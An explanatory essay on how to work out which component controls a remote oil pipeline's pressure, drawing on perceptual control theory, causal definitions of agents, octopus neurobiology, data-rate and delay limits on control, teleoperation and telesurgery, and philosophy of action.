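A real pipe has some resistance of its own, because less oil runs out of a valve as the pressure behind it falls. The prediction has to allow for this resistance, or the engineer will mistake it for control, as with the rod behind the statue.

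These results don't yet show that the computer is the controller. It might only forward the readings to the robots, each of which calculates its own turn. To check, the engineer can leave the readings unchanged and send one robot a false command for a quarter-turn. If the robot makes the turn and leaves the wheel there until the next command, the computer chooses the turns. If the robot ignores the command, or turns the wheel back because the pressure has changed, it chooses its own turns.

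Even then, the test has only identified what opposes changes in pressure. It hasn't shown whether the two valves serve the same goal, or whether the controller would act differently if turning a valve had a different effect.

### Changing how the world works

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would switch to a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. This definition excludes things that produce a good result by accident. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the flow, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

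To test for this kind of adaptation, the experimenter needs two sorts of variable. An object-level variable describes what happens on a particular occasion, such as how far a valve's handwheel turns or the resulting pressure. Each object-level variable has one mechanism variable, which specifies how that object-level variable depends on the others. The mechanism for the pressure includes the properties of the pipe, and the mechanism for the handwheel is the rule for choosing how far to turn it.

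The difference between an object-level intervention and a mechanism intervention is easiest to see in a system that repeats its task. Turning a wheel by hand once is an object-level intervention, and the system cannot prepare for it. Fitting a valve that opens in the opposite direction and leaving it in place for many runs is a mechanism intervention, and a system that can learn from earlier runs can change its rule in response.

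Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and by going left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that learns of the change will start going left. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

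To draw the graph, one changes a single variable, holds all the others fixed except the one being watched, and adds an arrow if the watched variable responds. In the mouse example, the mechanisms for the cheese and the ice both get arrows to the mouse's decision rule. The mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese, so the two arrows mean different things.

Kenton and colleagues capture this with terminal edges. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions. First, V's mechanism must still respond to changes in W's mechanism when the experimenter stops W from affecting anything downstream, which indicates that W matters for its own sake. Second, V's mechanism must stop responding to those changes when the experimenter stops V from affecting anything, which indicates that V adapts because of what it can bring about.

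The arrow from the cheese meets both conditions, but the arrow from the ice fails the first, because a mouse whose position did not affect whether it got the cheese would have no reason to adapt to the ice.

A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through a chain. Kenton and colleagues prove that this method gives the right answer if, among other things, every agent always responds in the best available way and the experimenter can set each mechanism as required. They also assume that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to just one agent, which is the assumption that causes the most trouble when counting agents.

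### One program with two valves, or two programs

Suppose first that one program chooses how far to turn each valve, and that it can learn. The object-level variables are the inlet turn, the outlet turn, the pressure, and a score that is highest at 50 bar. An arrow runs from each turn to the pressure, and another runs from the pressure to the score.

If the engineer changes the scoring so that the best pressure is 55 bar, the program changes its rule for the inlet turn, even when the outlet rule stays fixed. Nothing downstream of the score explains this response, so the arrow from the scoring mechanism to the inlet rule is a terminal edge. The same is true of the arrow to the outlet rule. Both decisions are therefore connected to the same utility and belong to one agent. The graph does not include the radio or the 100 km between the valves.

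Now suppose two programs have separate targets. The inlet program's target is a pressure of 50 bar, and the outlet program's target is a delivery rate of 200 litres a second to the refinery. The graph needs two more variables, the delivery rate and a score for it. The delivery rate depends on the outlet turn and also on the pressure, because higher pressure pushes more oil through the same opening.

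When the engineer raises the pressure target to 55 bar, the inlet program may let in more oil. More oil then reaches the refinery, so the outlet program partly closes its valve. If the engineer changes the target while holding the inlet rule fixed, the outlet rule stays the same, so the target affects the outlet program only through the inlet program. One terminal edge runs from the pressure score to the inlet rule and another from the delivery score to the outlet rule. Nothing connects the two pairs, so there are two agents.

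| Change, with the other mechanisms held fixed | One program | Two programs |
|---|---|---|
| A new pressure target | Both rules adapt | Only the inlet rule adapts |
| A new delivery target | No such target | Only the outlet rule adapts |
| A new outlet rule | The inlet rule adapts | The inlet rule adapts |
| A new inlet rule | The outlet rule adapts | The outlet rule adapts |

The last two rows are the same for both arrangements, so mutual adaptation alone does not prove that there is one agent. Two rival shops also adjust their prices to each other. We also need to know whether the rules adapt for the sake of the same outcome.

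Kenton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose actions. In their model, the actor tries to choose an action with a high estimate, while the critic tries to make its estimates match the actual reward. If the environment changes, the critic revises its estimates and the actor then changes its actions, but the actor does not respond to the environment when the critic's rule is held fixed. The method therefore finds two agents. It finds a single agent when the same system is modeled with fewer variables, and Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate.

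The method can also assign decisions made at different times to one agent. In another of the paper's examples, a learning system makes two decisions in succession, and a human may override either one. Both decisions serve the same utility, and the system's rules depend on how the overriding works. On the pipeline, a program's turns at nine and ten o'clock could likewise belong to one agent, even if the operator sometimes cancels a command.

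### When the rule miscounts

The rule for grouping decisions goes wrong when two agents want the same thing. Kenton and colleagues consider a human and a robot that helps the human. Both try to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows them, and the robot has to infer them from what the human does. Because every decision connects to the same utility, the method assigns all the decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and suggest that a condition on what each agent remembers might correct it.

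Both robots on the pipeline may have the same target. Suppose two firms each install a program that aims for 50 bar, and neither program receives anything from the other. The graph would still show one agent. This result is therefore better evidence of a common goal than of a single agent, since decision points can have a common payoff without sharing information.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects more broadly that the method leaves "mechanism" undefined. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent in only one of the two versions. Kenton and colleagues partly address this by distinguishing changes that last over many runs from changes to a single run. This distinction helps with a learning program that repeats its task, but it is less clear how to apply it to a pipeline that runs continuously and has only one major leak.

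*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also objects that the model has to include variables for utilities, and that the method is too theoretical to apply in practice. The number of experiments illustrates the second problem. The model with one program has four object-level variables and four mechanisms, which makes 56 ordered pairs to check. Even if each variable had only two possible values, there would be 64 settings of the other six for each pair, or up to 3,584 comparisons, which nobody would run on a working pipeline. Kenton and colleagues note that faster procedures exist and that experiments are easy to run in simulation. For a real installation, the graph is probably most useful for choosing the few interventions worth making.

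### The octopus arm without the brain

Biologists can sometimes locate a controller more directly by cutting the connection to it. The octopus is a good subject because so much of its nervous system is in its arms. *Motor control pathways in the nervous system of Octopus vulgaris arm* (Zullo, Eichenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the arm as a tightly packed array of small muscle fibres. The arm has no rigid skeleton and could bend almost anywhere, so controlling every part of it from the brain would be very demanding.

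An octopus reaches for something with a fairly standard movement, in which a bend travels along the arm towards the tip and the arm straightens behind it. According to *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion*, central control of this movement involves only three or four quantities. Two set the direction of the base of the arm, one governs the wave of stiffening that pushes the bend along, and a fourth may govern how the arm lengthens and straightens.

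In 2001, Sumbre and colleagues tested whether an octopus arm could extend without the brain. They applied a short train of electrical pulses to the exposed nerve fibres of the nerve cord in amputated arms. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* reports that the arms extended as they do in normal reaching, so the program that generates the extension must be in the arm's own nerves and muscles. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* adds that arms separated from the brain can also grip with their suckers, probe and recoil.

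The experiment is strong evidence about where the pattern of movement comes from, but weaker evidence about where the decision to reach comes from, because the experimenters supplied the trigger and a severed arm has no animal to choose what to reach for. In an intact octopus, the brain seems to select the behaviour while the arm works out the details from what it senses locally. The experiment also doesn't establish control in Powers's sense, because an arm that ran through a fixed sequence without correcting for pushes would extend in the same way after each pulse.

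Experiments with food come closer to that kind of control because the response depends on what the arm senses. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes isolated arms that accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in quinine hydrochloride, a noxious chemical. *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* reports recordings from a detached arm in which the number of nerve impulses in the first 100 milliseconds after a stimulus predicted how the arm would move.

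The rejection of food also shows that removing a part can stop a response that the part doesn't produce. An octopus arm with no brain can reject objects, but octopuses stopped rejecting them after experimenters removed the upper part of the brain and left the lower part in place. *Designing Brains for Pain* explains that the lower part inhibits the reflex, while a region in the upper part called the inferior frontal system facilitates it. When the experimenters spared that region, the response returned.

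An engineer could make the same mistake on the pipeline by concluding that the computer chooses the robots' turns because both robots stop when it is switched off. The robots may just as well have their own pressure controllers and a safety lock that stops them whenever they lose the computer's signal. The engineer could test this by switching off both the computer and the lock. If the robots have their own controllers, they should keep working.

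A central controller may leave many details of a movement to the limbs. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* reports that stimulating the highest motor centres in the octopus brain produced identical movements in several arms and could not move a single arm on its own. One hypothesis is that the brain sends the same command to every arm involved in a behaviour. Similarly, the pipeline's computer might send "raise the pressure" to both robots and leave each to work out how far to turn its wheel. The computer would then be the controller that decides whether to raise the pressure, while each robot would control how far its own wheel moves.

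### Backups and loops within loops

Powers's rule for ruling out sensors fails if the system has a spare. Suppose the computer can use either of two pressure gauges. Disconnecting just one makes no difference, because the computer switches to the other, so each gauge appears to be the wrong sensor. The gauges have to be removed together, like the robots that can each compensate for a small disturbance.

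A backup controller is harder to detect because it may do nothing until the main one fails. Suppose each robot has a pressure program that starts 90 seconds after the computer stops sending signals. If the line leaks 10 litres a second, it loses 900 litres in that time, and the pressure drops by 0.9 bar before recovering. An engineer who checks the pressure an hour later will conclude that the computer was not needed. A continuous pressure record shows the drop, and so when control passed from the computer to the robots' programs.

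Some backups also tolerate larger errors than the main controller does. In Powers's example, once the experimenter disconnects the strain gauges and the statue leans noticeably, a groundskeeper leaps out of the bushes and arrests the experimenter. The groundskeeper may be a second control system for the same statue, but a gentle push would not have revealed this, so it is worth repeating the test with disturbances too large for the first controller to correct.

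When one control loop contains another, the test can succeed at several levels. If someone leans on the inlet handwheel, the robot pushes back and the wheel's angle stays the same, so the angle is a controlled variable and the robot's onboard computer controls it. But this doesn't show that the computer controls the pressure. In Powers's theory, a higher-level control system acts by changing the targets of the systems below it. One can therefore tell the levels apart by disturbing each variable and seeing which one changes to keep the other steady. Here, a leak causes the angle to change while the pressure stays almost constant, so the controller of the pressure is whatever sets the target for the angle.

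Tracing a movement back through its causes can also help identify the controller. Juel and colleagues did this for their simulated animals by finding the direct causes of a motor state, then the causes of those causes, and so on, until only sensors remained or they had taken 15 steps. Tracing a quarter-turn of the handwheel would lead first to the robot's onboard computer, then to the radio command, and then to the control-room computer's comparison of the pressure with its target. Stopping at the first step would wrongly identify the onboard computer as the controller. A connection alone doesn't show that a component contributed to a movement. In one of their examples, a sensor wired to both motors did not contribute to the movement at one moment but did at another.

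### A designer who adapts the system from outside

A thermostat alone is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would probably have made a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most trained software the same way, because the training process adapts to a change in what actions do, while the finished policy generally does not.

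Suppose the pipeline computer applies a fixed formula, and a contractor fits an inlet valve that opens in the opposite direction. During the same leak of 10 litres a second, the commands that used to raise the inflow by 6 now lower it by 6, while the outlet robot still cuts the outflow by 4. The line loses 12 litres a second, so the pressure falls faster than it would with no control. An engineer sees this and reverses a sign in the formula, and the pressure recovers by the afternoon.

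The installation failed to adapt within ten minutes, but it adapted over the whole day because the engineer altered it. The test must therefore specify how long the system has to respond and who may alter it in that time. Otherwise, if the test is long enough, the engineer's work will be counted as the installation's.

The outside influence can also be automatic. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system that tries to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. If the model is built from past user data, a change in how people react will change it, and the recommendations will adapt. This can happen even though an ordinary diagram of the system's decisions doesn't show the connection. A pipeline program that a server retrains every night on the day's readings would adapt to a reversed valve in much the same way, without an engineer's help. The server would belong inside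 the boundary for any task that includes adapting to changes in the equipment.

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This seems right as an account of where the goal came from, but it is less helpful for deciding what is holding the pressure steady while the engineer is asleep. Powers's test is more useful for that task, and by that test the computer is the controller even if its formula never changes.

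### Goals far from the controller

The outcome that a system ultimately pursues may be many causal steps beyond its actuators. Optimisation at a distance is the idea that an interesting kind of agent must steer something "far away" in a network of causes and effects. Distance here is the number of causal steps between the agent's actions and the result, so a motor at the end of a 100 km cable can be closer than something in the same room. The agent can also steer its own future condition, as an animal does when it looks for food.

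The condition rules out goals that fit anything. One can describe a rock as wanting to do whatever it does. The same trick works on real agents, because one can turn any goal about a distant outcome X into a goal about the action a:

u′(a) = E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here u scores the outcome, and u′ gives each action the average score of the outcomes it would lead to. A program that aims for 50 bar therefore also fits the description "prefers to open the inlet by a quarter-turn". The reverse is not generally true, because a program can have a preference for certain actions without steering anything beyond them.

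A distant goal can make some parts of the search easier. Most of what happens at the handwheel, such as the exact grip of the robot's fingers, has no effect 100 km down the line, where the flow is nearly all that matters. An engineer can therefore follow only the few quantities that still have an effect at that distance. The exact position of the agent's boundary along the path also matters less, because the same few quantities cross it wherever it is.

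But distance also makes it easy to stop the search too early. Suppose the program's real goal is to deliver a certain amount of oil to the refinery each month, and it holds 50 bar only because that usually achieves the goal. In a ten-minute test, it behaves exactly like a program whose final goal is 50 bar. Kenton and colleagues' method also misidentifies the pressure as the final goal if the model ends there. They point out that when a model omits a utility, the method labels the variables that lead to it as utilities instead.

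To find out whether the program maintains the pressure only to supply the refinery, the engineer can supply the refinery from a storage tank for a while, so that its deliveries no longer depend on the pipeline. If the program then lets the pressure drift, it was maintaining the pressure only for the deliveries. The program that set the monthly delivery may be outside the control room. For example, a scheduler at head office could set the pressure target each morning, in which case the pipeline computer is the controller for the pressure and the scheduler is the controller for the delivery.

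## Working out what a distant controller can control

A computer that can hold a pipeline's pressure steady from 100 km away may not be able to keep the robots upright from the same place. Its link to the robots has a limited data rate, the number of bits it carries per second. There is also a loop delay, the total time from a measurement to the movement that responds to it. How much either limit matters depends on how quickly errors grow without correction.

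If the computer stops sending commands, the pressure stays roughly where it is until supply or demand changes. A robot that stops balancing falls over, and the further it leans, the faster it falls. Control engineers call a plant unstable when small errors grow by themselves in this way. A growing error x follows

x(t) = x(0)e^{pt}

where p is the growth rate. A standing robot is roughly an inverted pendulum, a weight balanced on top of a rod. If the weight is 1 metre above the ankle, then

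p = √(g/l) = √(9.81/1) ≈ 3.13 per second

so the error doubles every 0.22 seconds and multiplies by about 23 in a second.

### One bit for every doubling

The data-rate theorem gives the least information that a controller needs to keep such errors in check. For a linear plant, meaning one that responds in proportion to what acts on it, the channel has to carry

R > (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / ln 2 bits per second

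where the sum covers every unstable mode, or independent way in which an error can grow. Dividing a growth rate by ln 2 gives the number of doublings per second, so the theorem requires at least one bit per doubling. For the 1-metre pendulum, that is about 4.5 bits a second. A robot that can topple both forwards and sideways needs about 9, and one computer balancing two such robots needs about 18.

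Suppose the latest message puts the robot's error within a 1 cm range. A second later, that range has grown to 23 cm. To narrow it to 1 cm again, the next message has to identify which of 23 segments, each 1 cm wide, contains the error, and that takes log₂ 23, or about 4.5 bits. With fewer bits, the range keeps widening until no single command suits every possible error. Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting timing information in event-triggered stabilization of linear systems with disturbances*, state the result for one mode and add that it doesn't depend on how the feedback is arranged. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the equivalent formula for several modes in a system that runs in discrete steps.

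The timing of messages can also carry information. Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, balanced an 18 cm plywood pendulum with two small propellers. Its growth rate was 7.32 per second, so the theorem requires 10.56 bits a second, but the messages contained only 8.66. Their timing supplied the rest. The sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate was wrong by a set amount, so a message's arrival showed the size of the error, and a single bit could show its direction.

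That worked when the delay was at most 6 milliseconds. When the delay could reach 15 milliseconds, a message's arrival time indicated less precisely when the sensor had sent it, and each message needed 7 bits. *Event-triggered stabilization of disturbed linear systems over digital channels* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and colleagues, 2018) reports that, with large delays, this method needs more message bits than the theorem's minimum.

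The theorem guarantees only that errors stay within some limit, which may be too wide for the job. Zampieri (2007), in *Feedback control under data rate constraints*, describes the trade-off between the data rate and how far the plant strays. The basic version of the theorem also assumes that every bit arrives intact. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that over a common type of noisy channel, the probability of an error can fall only slowly as its size increases, even if the channel has enough capacity on average. A pressure controller may tolerate a rare large error, but one would make a balancing robot fall.

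A few dozen bits a second is very little, even with a generous margin for these complications. An ordinary video call uses tens of thousands of times as much. The data rate will therefore seldom prevent a distant computer from balancing a robot, but the delay easily can.

### What a delay does to a correction

The robot keeps tipping while a reading travels to the computer and a command travels back. The computer can try to predict how far, but any error in the reading grows as the robot leans further.

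Engineers measure the damage with the complementary sensitivity. Suppose a tilt sensor's reading wobbles slightly and shows leans that aren't there. The controller can't separate the false leans from the real ones, so it moves the robot in response to both. The complementary sensitivity is the size of the robot's resulting movement divided by the size of the false reading. It varies with how fast the reading wobbles, and its peak is its largest value across all speeds. If the peak is 5, a 1 cm wobble in the reading can make the robot sway by 5 cm.

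Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that for one unstable mode p and a loop delay τ, the peak is at least

e^{pτ}

whichever linear controller is used. To prove it, write P for the plant, C for the controller and T for the complementary sensitivity:

T(s) = P(s)C(s)e^{−τs} / (1 + P(s)C(s)e^{−τs})

Here s is the rate at which a signal grows or oscillates. At s = p, the plant's response is infinite, because an error that grows at this rate keeps growing without any input. The 1 in the denominator then makes no difference, so T(p) = 1. Removing the delay factor e^{−τs} from T doesn't change the peak, because a delay shifts a wave in time without changing its size. But at s = p the delay factor was e^{−pτ}, so what remains must equal e^{pτ} there. In a stable loop, the value at s = p can't exceed the peak over all steady waves, so the peak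 is at least e^{pτ}.

For the 1-metre pendulum in Earth's gravity, every extra 0.22 seconds of delay doubles this lower limit:

| Loop delay | Smallest possible peak | Sway from a 1 mm wobble in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 | 1.4 mm |
| 0.5 s | 4.8 | 4.8 mm |
| 2 s | 525 | About half a metre |
| 2.56 s (light to the Moon and back) | About 3,000 | About 3 metres |

A robot whose weight is 1 metre above its ankles can't sway by 3 metres and stay upright, so nobody on the Moon could balance a robot on Earth. In an idealised linear plant with a perfect sensor, a controller could still succeed, because it could predict the lean exactly. In practice there are also pushes that nobody can predict. If a push adds to the error at a rate w, the error by the time any response arrives is

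(w/p)(e^{pτ} − 1)

For a push of 1 cm per second, that is 1.2 cm after half a second and almost 10 metres after 2.56 seconds. The calculation applies to nonlinear controllers too, because no controller can respond to information it hasn't received. Balancing a robot on the Moon from Earth would be easier, because gravity there is about a sixth as strong, which lowers the growth rate to about 1.27 per second and the smallest peak to about 26.

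The growth rate also depends on where the weight is. Leong and Doyle point out that an ordinary stick behaves like a pendulum two-thirds as long, because its weight is spread along it. A robot built like a uniform stick 1 metre tall would have a growth rate of about 3.8 instead of 3.13, which raises the minimum data rate to 5.5 bits a second and the smallest peak at half a second to 6.8. Shorter sticks are harder to balance because their growth rate is higher, so a smaller robot needs a faster loop.

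The position of the sensor can matter as much as the delay. If someone balances a stick while looking at a low point on it, the stick can swing without that point moving much. Leong and Doyle's limit then becomes

e^{pτ} × |(p + q)/(p − q)|, with q = √(g/(l − l₀))

where l₀ is the height of the point the person watches. With a typical human delay of 0.3 seconds, the smallest peak is 2.6 for someone watching the top of a 1-metre pendulum and about 15 for someone watching its midpoint. Looking at the midpoint is therefore as harmful as adding another 0.56 seconds of delay. A faster link can't make up for a badly placed sensor, and neither can a cleverer program. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) applies a similar limit to controllers that learn to act on what they perceive, and there too it holds for any controller.

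### Giving movements or giving goals

How people control a distant machine depends on the delay. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes direct control from supervisory control. In direct control, the robot copies the operator's movements and has no autonomy. In supervisory control, the operator gives higher-level commands and the robot uses its own sensors to carry them out. Many systems fall between the two, such as those where the operator steers an arm and a local program limits how hard it presses.

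An operator can directly control a remote device despite a long delay by slowing down. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, inserted a delay between an operator's controls and a remote manipulator. Most operators spontaneously adopted a strategy of making one movement, waiting to see the result, and then making the next. This works because the manipulator stays where it is during the wait. Nobody can balance a falling robot this way, because it keeps falling while the operator waits.

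A direct link that lets the operator feel the forces on a remote arm can work even with a delay of several seconds. *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling* (Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues, 2004) reports a 1999 experiment in which operators on the ground used an arm on a Japanese satellite to trace a slope and put a peg in a hole, with a round-trip delay of about 7 seconds. A remote controller couldn't keep a robot balanced with that delay, but an arm fixed to a satellite doesn't need balancing. Its growth rate p is zero, so e^{pτ} is 1 however long the delay τ is, and the limit on unstable plants doesn't apply.

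Waiting is slow, though, and a local loop can save much of the time. Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues, in *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, compared three ways for Robonaut, NASA's humanoid robot, to grasp a fixed handrail:

| How Robonaut grasped the handrail | Time | Peak force |
|---|---|---|
| A person controlled it without delay | 25 s | 117 N |
| A person controlled it with a 2-second round trip | 48 s | 137 N |
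| A local program controlled it | 35 s | 28 N |

The local program was slower than a person working without delay but faster than a person working with it, and it pressed much less hard than either. Delay probably doesn't explain all of the difference in force, because the human operators had only visual feedback, whereas the program limited the arm's forces. These were also early trials of a single action, and the rail didn't move.

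The same team wanted the operator to work ahead of the robot in a virtual copy of its surroundings. Software predicted what the operator was about to do, such as reach for a particular handrail, and sent the prediction to the robot as a goal. They intended the system for places such as the Moon. They give the round-trip signal delay there as about 1.5 seconds, although light alone takes 2.56 seconds.

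*Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) describes a range of options for how much to leave to the local loop. At one end, a local controller takes over only when the arm touches something, and at the other, the robot carries out larger parts of the task by itself.

### Surgery across continents

Long-distance surgery is mostly direct control, and its delays are short. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial, which assigned 72 patients in China to have a robotic prostate or kidney operation with the surgeon either nearby or in another city. The cities were 1,000 to 2,800 km apart, and the average network round trip was between 20.1 and 47.5 milliseconds, depending on the route. All 32 remote operations that took place as planned succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The one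 failure was a robot fault before the anaesthetic, when equipment crushed a cable.

The trial was designed to rule out a drop of more than 10 percentage points in the chance of success, and it did. It was too small to measure rare failures, and the medical teams judged success themselves, though by criteria fixed in advance. A local surgeon could also take over, using a second console in the patient's operating room. The result supports remote surgery over a good network with that backup, but it is little evidence of how much delay surgeons can tolerate. At 47.5 milliseconds, even the 1-metre pendulum has a smallest peak of only about 1.2.

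Intercontinental operations come closer to testing this. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports four consecutive operations between Asia and the Middle East with an average delay of 164 milliseconds, in which the local surgeon never had to take over. The signals travelled 28,000 km there and back, and light takes about 140 milliseconds to travel that far in optical fibre, so better equipment could not shorten the delay much. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg with a total delay of 155 milliseconds, according to *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery*.

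These figures may not be comparable. *Telemedicine and 5G Technologies* explains that the usual measurement is a network "ping", the time a packet of data takes to reach the other end and return. The loop delay also includes the time taken by the camera, the video processing and the robot. Accounts of the same operation can also differ. In March 2026, a surgeon in London removed the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar. The delay was 48 milliseconds according to Fox News' *Remote robot surgery removes cancer 1,500 miles away*, but 60 according to Thubron's *London doctor carries out remote robot surgery on cancer patient*.

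Surgeons often cite 150 milliseconds as the longest tolerable delay, but Stephen Bartlett, a transplant surgeon at the University of Illinois Chicago, calls that figure conjecture. The university said in 2026 that his team's surgeons could operate safely with a total delay of 378 milliseconds. The robot accounted for 50 milliseconds, the fibre link for 28, and the team added 300 to imitate a satellite link. The university is reporting on its own team, but the claim is plausible because tissue mostly stays where the surgeon leaves it, so a surgeon can work more slowly or pause, as Ferrell's operators did. Sudden bleeding would leave less time to slow down or pause.

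A short delay doesn't guarantee that the remote surgeon will finish the operation. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports an average delay of 12 milliseconds across five operations, one of which the team switched to local control.

### Rovers on Mars

Signals between Earth and Mars take several minutes, so a driver on Earth steering a rover around each rock would have to wait that long after every small movement. Niemeyer and colleagues describe how the operator instead sets the goal of a movement and the rover reaches it by itself, using its own sensors. This is the clearest form of supervisory control, and rovers have driven on Mars this way for years.

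The rovers are also designed to avoid the balancing problem. If someone on Earth had to keep a 1-metre pendulum upright on Mars with a delay of five minutes, the smallest peak would be a number with about 250 digits, even in Mars's weaker gravity. A rover on wheels stands still until the next command arrives, so it doesn't need a fast balancing loop, and its local program only has to deal with problems that arise while it is driving.

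### Which pipeline loops can be remote

On the pipeline, the pressure loop is much like the arm on the satellite. In the simple model of the line, an error in the pressure doesn't grow by itself. The growth rate is zero, which means that the data-rate theorem sets no minimum above zero and the delay limit is 1. A distant computer can therefore control the pressure over a slow link, but it must not correct too strongly. If it removes a fraction K of the latest reported error each second, the loop is stable only when

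Kτ < π/2

K can be almost 0.8 with a delay of two seconds, which is far more than is needed to control the pressure. If the delay is five minutes, K has to be below about 0.005, because a stronger controller would keep responding to errors it had already corrected. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes this kind of limit as a constraint on bandwidth, which is how fast a loop can respond.

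A stable loop may still respond too late to be useful. A leak of 10 litres a second lowers the pressure by 0.01 bar per second. If the oil company can tolerate a drop of 0.5 bar, the loop has 50 seconds to start correcting. In a real pipe, some of this time passes before the pressure change reaches a gauge. The change travels through oil at roughly 1 km per second and takes over a minute and a half to cross the whole pipe, so adding gauges along the line helps more than a faster radio would. Slamming a valve shut can also cause a surge before any command can arrive, so each robot needs a local limit on how fast it closes its valve.

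The figures below are rough estimates for this invented pipeline:

| Loop | What happens without correction | Delay it can tolerate | Where it should run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | The error doubles every 0.22 s | About 0.2 s | In the robot |
| Grip on the handwheel | The hand slips | A few tenths of a second | In the robot |
| Angle of the handwheel | The wheel stays where it is | Several seconds | In the robot or the control room |
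| Pressure | It falls by 0.01 bar per second in a leak | Up to 50 s | In the control room |
| Choice of target | Deliveries gradually stop matching orders | Hours | At head office |

The distance of 100 km doesn't settle where the balancing has to happen. A radio signal covers it in a third of a millisecond, and with a total loop delay of 50 milliseconds the smallest peak is less than 1.2. On a good day, the control room could probably balance both robots. But if the link then dropped out for one second, any error would multiply by 23. With the 2-second delay that is harmless for the pressure, the control room couldn't balance them at all. A sensible engineer would put the balance loop in the robots even with a fast link. (Delay between the robots is a separate problem, which arises when each has to act before it can hear from the other.)

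### A second controller without a second agent

The delay limit shows that a controller near the legs has to correct the robot's balance, but it doesn't show that this controller has its own goal for the pressure. A controller only has to turn sensed information into commands.

Human bodies contain local loops for the same reason. Leong and Doyle suggest holding your head still and shaking a hand in front of your eyes, then holding the hand still and shaking your head at the same speed. The hand looks more blurred when the hand moves, because the eyes have to follow it using vision, which is slow. When the head moves, a fast reflex called the vestibulo-ocular reflex keeps the gaze steady, using the same eye muscles. The reflex is a separate controller that steadies the view while the person chooses what to look at, but we don't usually count it as a second agent.

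A robot's balance loop plays a similar part. If the engineer changes the pressure target from 50 bar to 55, the loop still keeps the robot upright, because it responds to tilt and has no information about the pressure. If the engineer replaced the robot's legs with a wide base on wheels, the robot would no longer need a balance loop. It would be odd if that reduced the number of agents holding the pressure.

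The balance loop may count as an agent for the task of standing, since it arguably fits the working definition, with staying upright as its goal. But it isn't a second agent for the task of holding the pressure, just as the eye reflex isn't a second reader of this sentence.

Other local loops make more decisions. On Robonaut, a local module estimated how reliable each predicted command was before the robot acted on it. A pipeline robot might choose its own route to the valve, or refuse a turn that would break the wheel. The delay may be a good reason to let a robot make such choices, but whether they make it a separate agent depends on what it chooses and for what purpose.

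## Deciding whether a remote device is a body part, a tool or another agent

When the outlet robot turns its handwheel on a command from the control room, the same command and movement can fit at least three descriptions. The computer may have turned the wheel itself, as a person does with a hand. It may have used the robot to turn the wheel, as a person uses a wrench. Or it may have got another agent to turn it, as a supervisor does by phoning a technician.

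These descriptions are hard to tell apart partly because most of our ideas about action come from people moving their own bodies. A person normally has a body in one piece, uses the same one every day and controls it alone. Remote devices can change any of these conditions. Someone who steers a robot in another city acts through a body that is not attached to them. Someone who steers several robots acts through more than one body, and when two people steer the same robot, each acts through a body the other also controls.

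### Acting at a distance

Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a physiologist who builds a mechanism that lets a person keep a distant moving object level by pumping a handle in the right way. The person is told only to keep the object level, and learns to do so with practice. She can then describe exactly what she is doing to the object, but only vaguely what her arm is doing. She knows that she is keeping the object level without calculating this from her arm movements.

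An operator who held the pipeline at 50 bar with a lever would be in the same position. "I'm keeping it at 50" would be a more accurate report than any description the operator could give of their wrist movements. An effect 100 km away can therefore be something an agent does, not just a consequence of something it does nearby.

This doesn't make the machinery in between part of the agent. The person in Anscombe's example keeps the object level, but neither the object nor the mechanism is part of her body. The example also depends on what people know about their own actions, and a pressure controller probably doesn't know anything in this sense. The closest equivalent to such knowledge is probably the quantity in which the computer stores its target, which is a pressure rather than the angle of a robot's elbow.

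In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley defines an action as a movement that the mover controls, and a movement as a change in the mover's own mental or physical properties. Building a house and writing a letter are still actions, but they consist of changes in the builder or writer, even though we describe them by their results. On this theory, another person's laughter or the fall of London Bridge can't be my action, however much I influence it.

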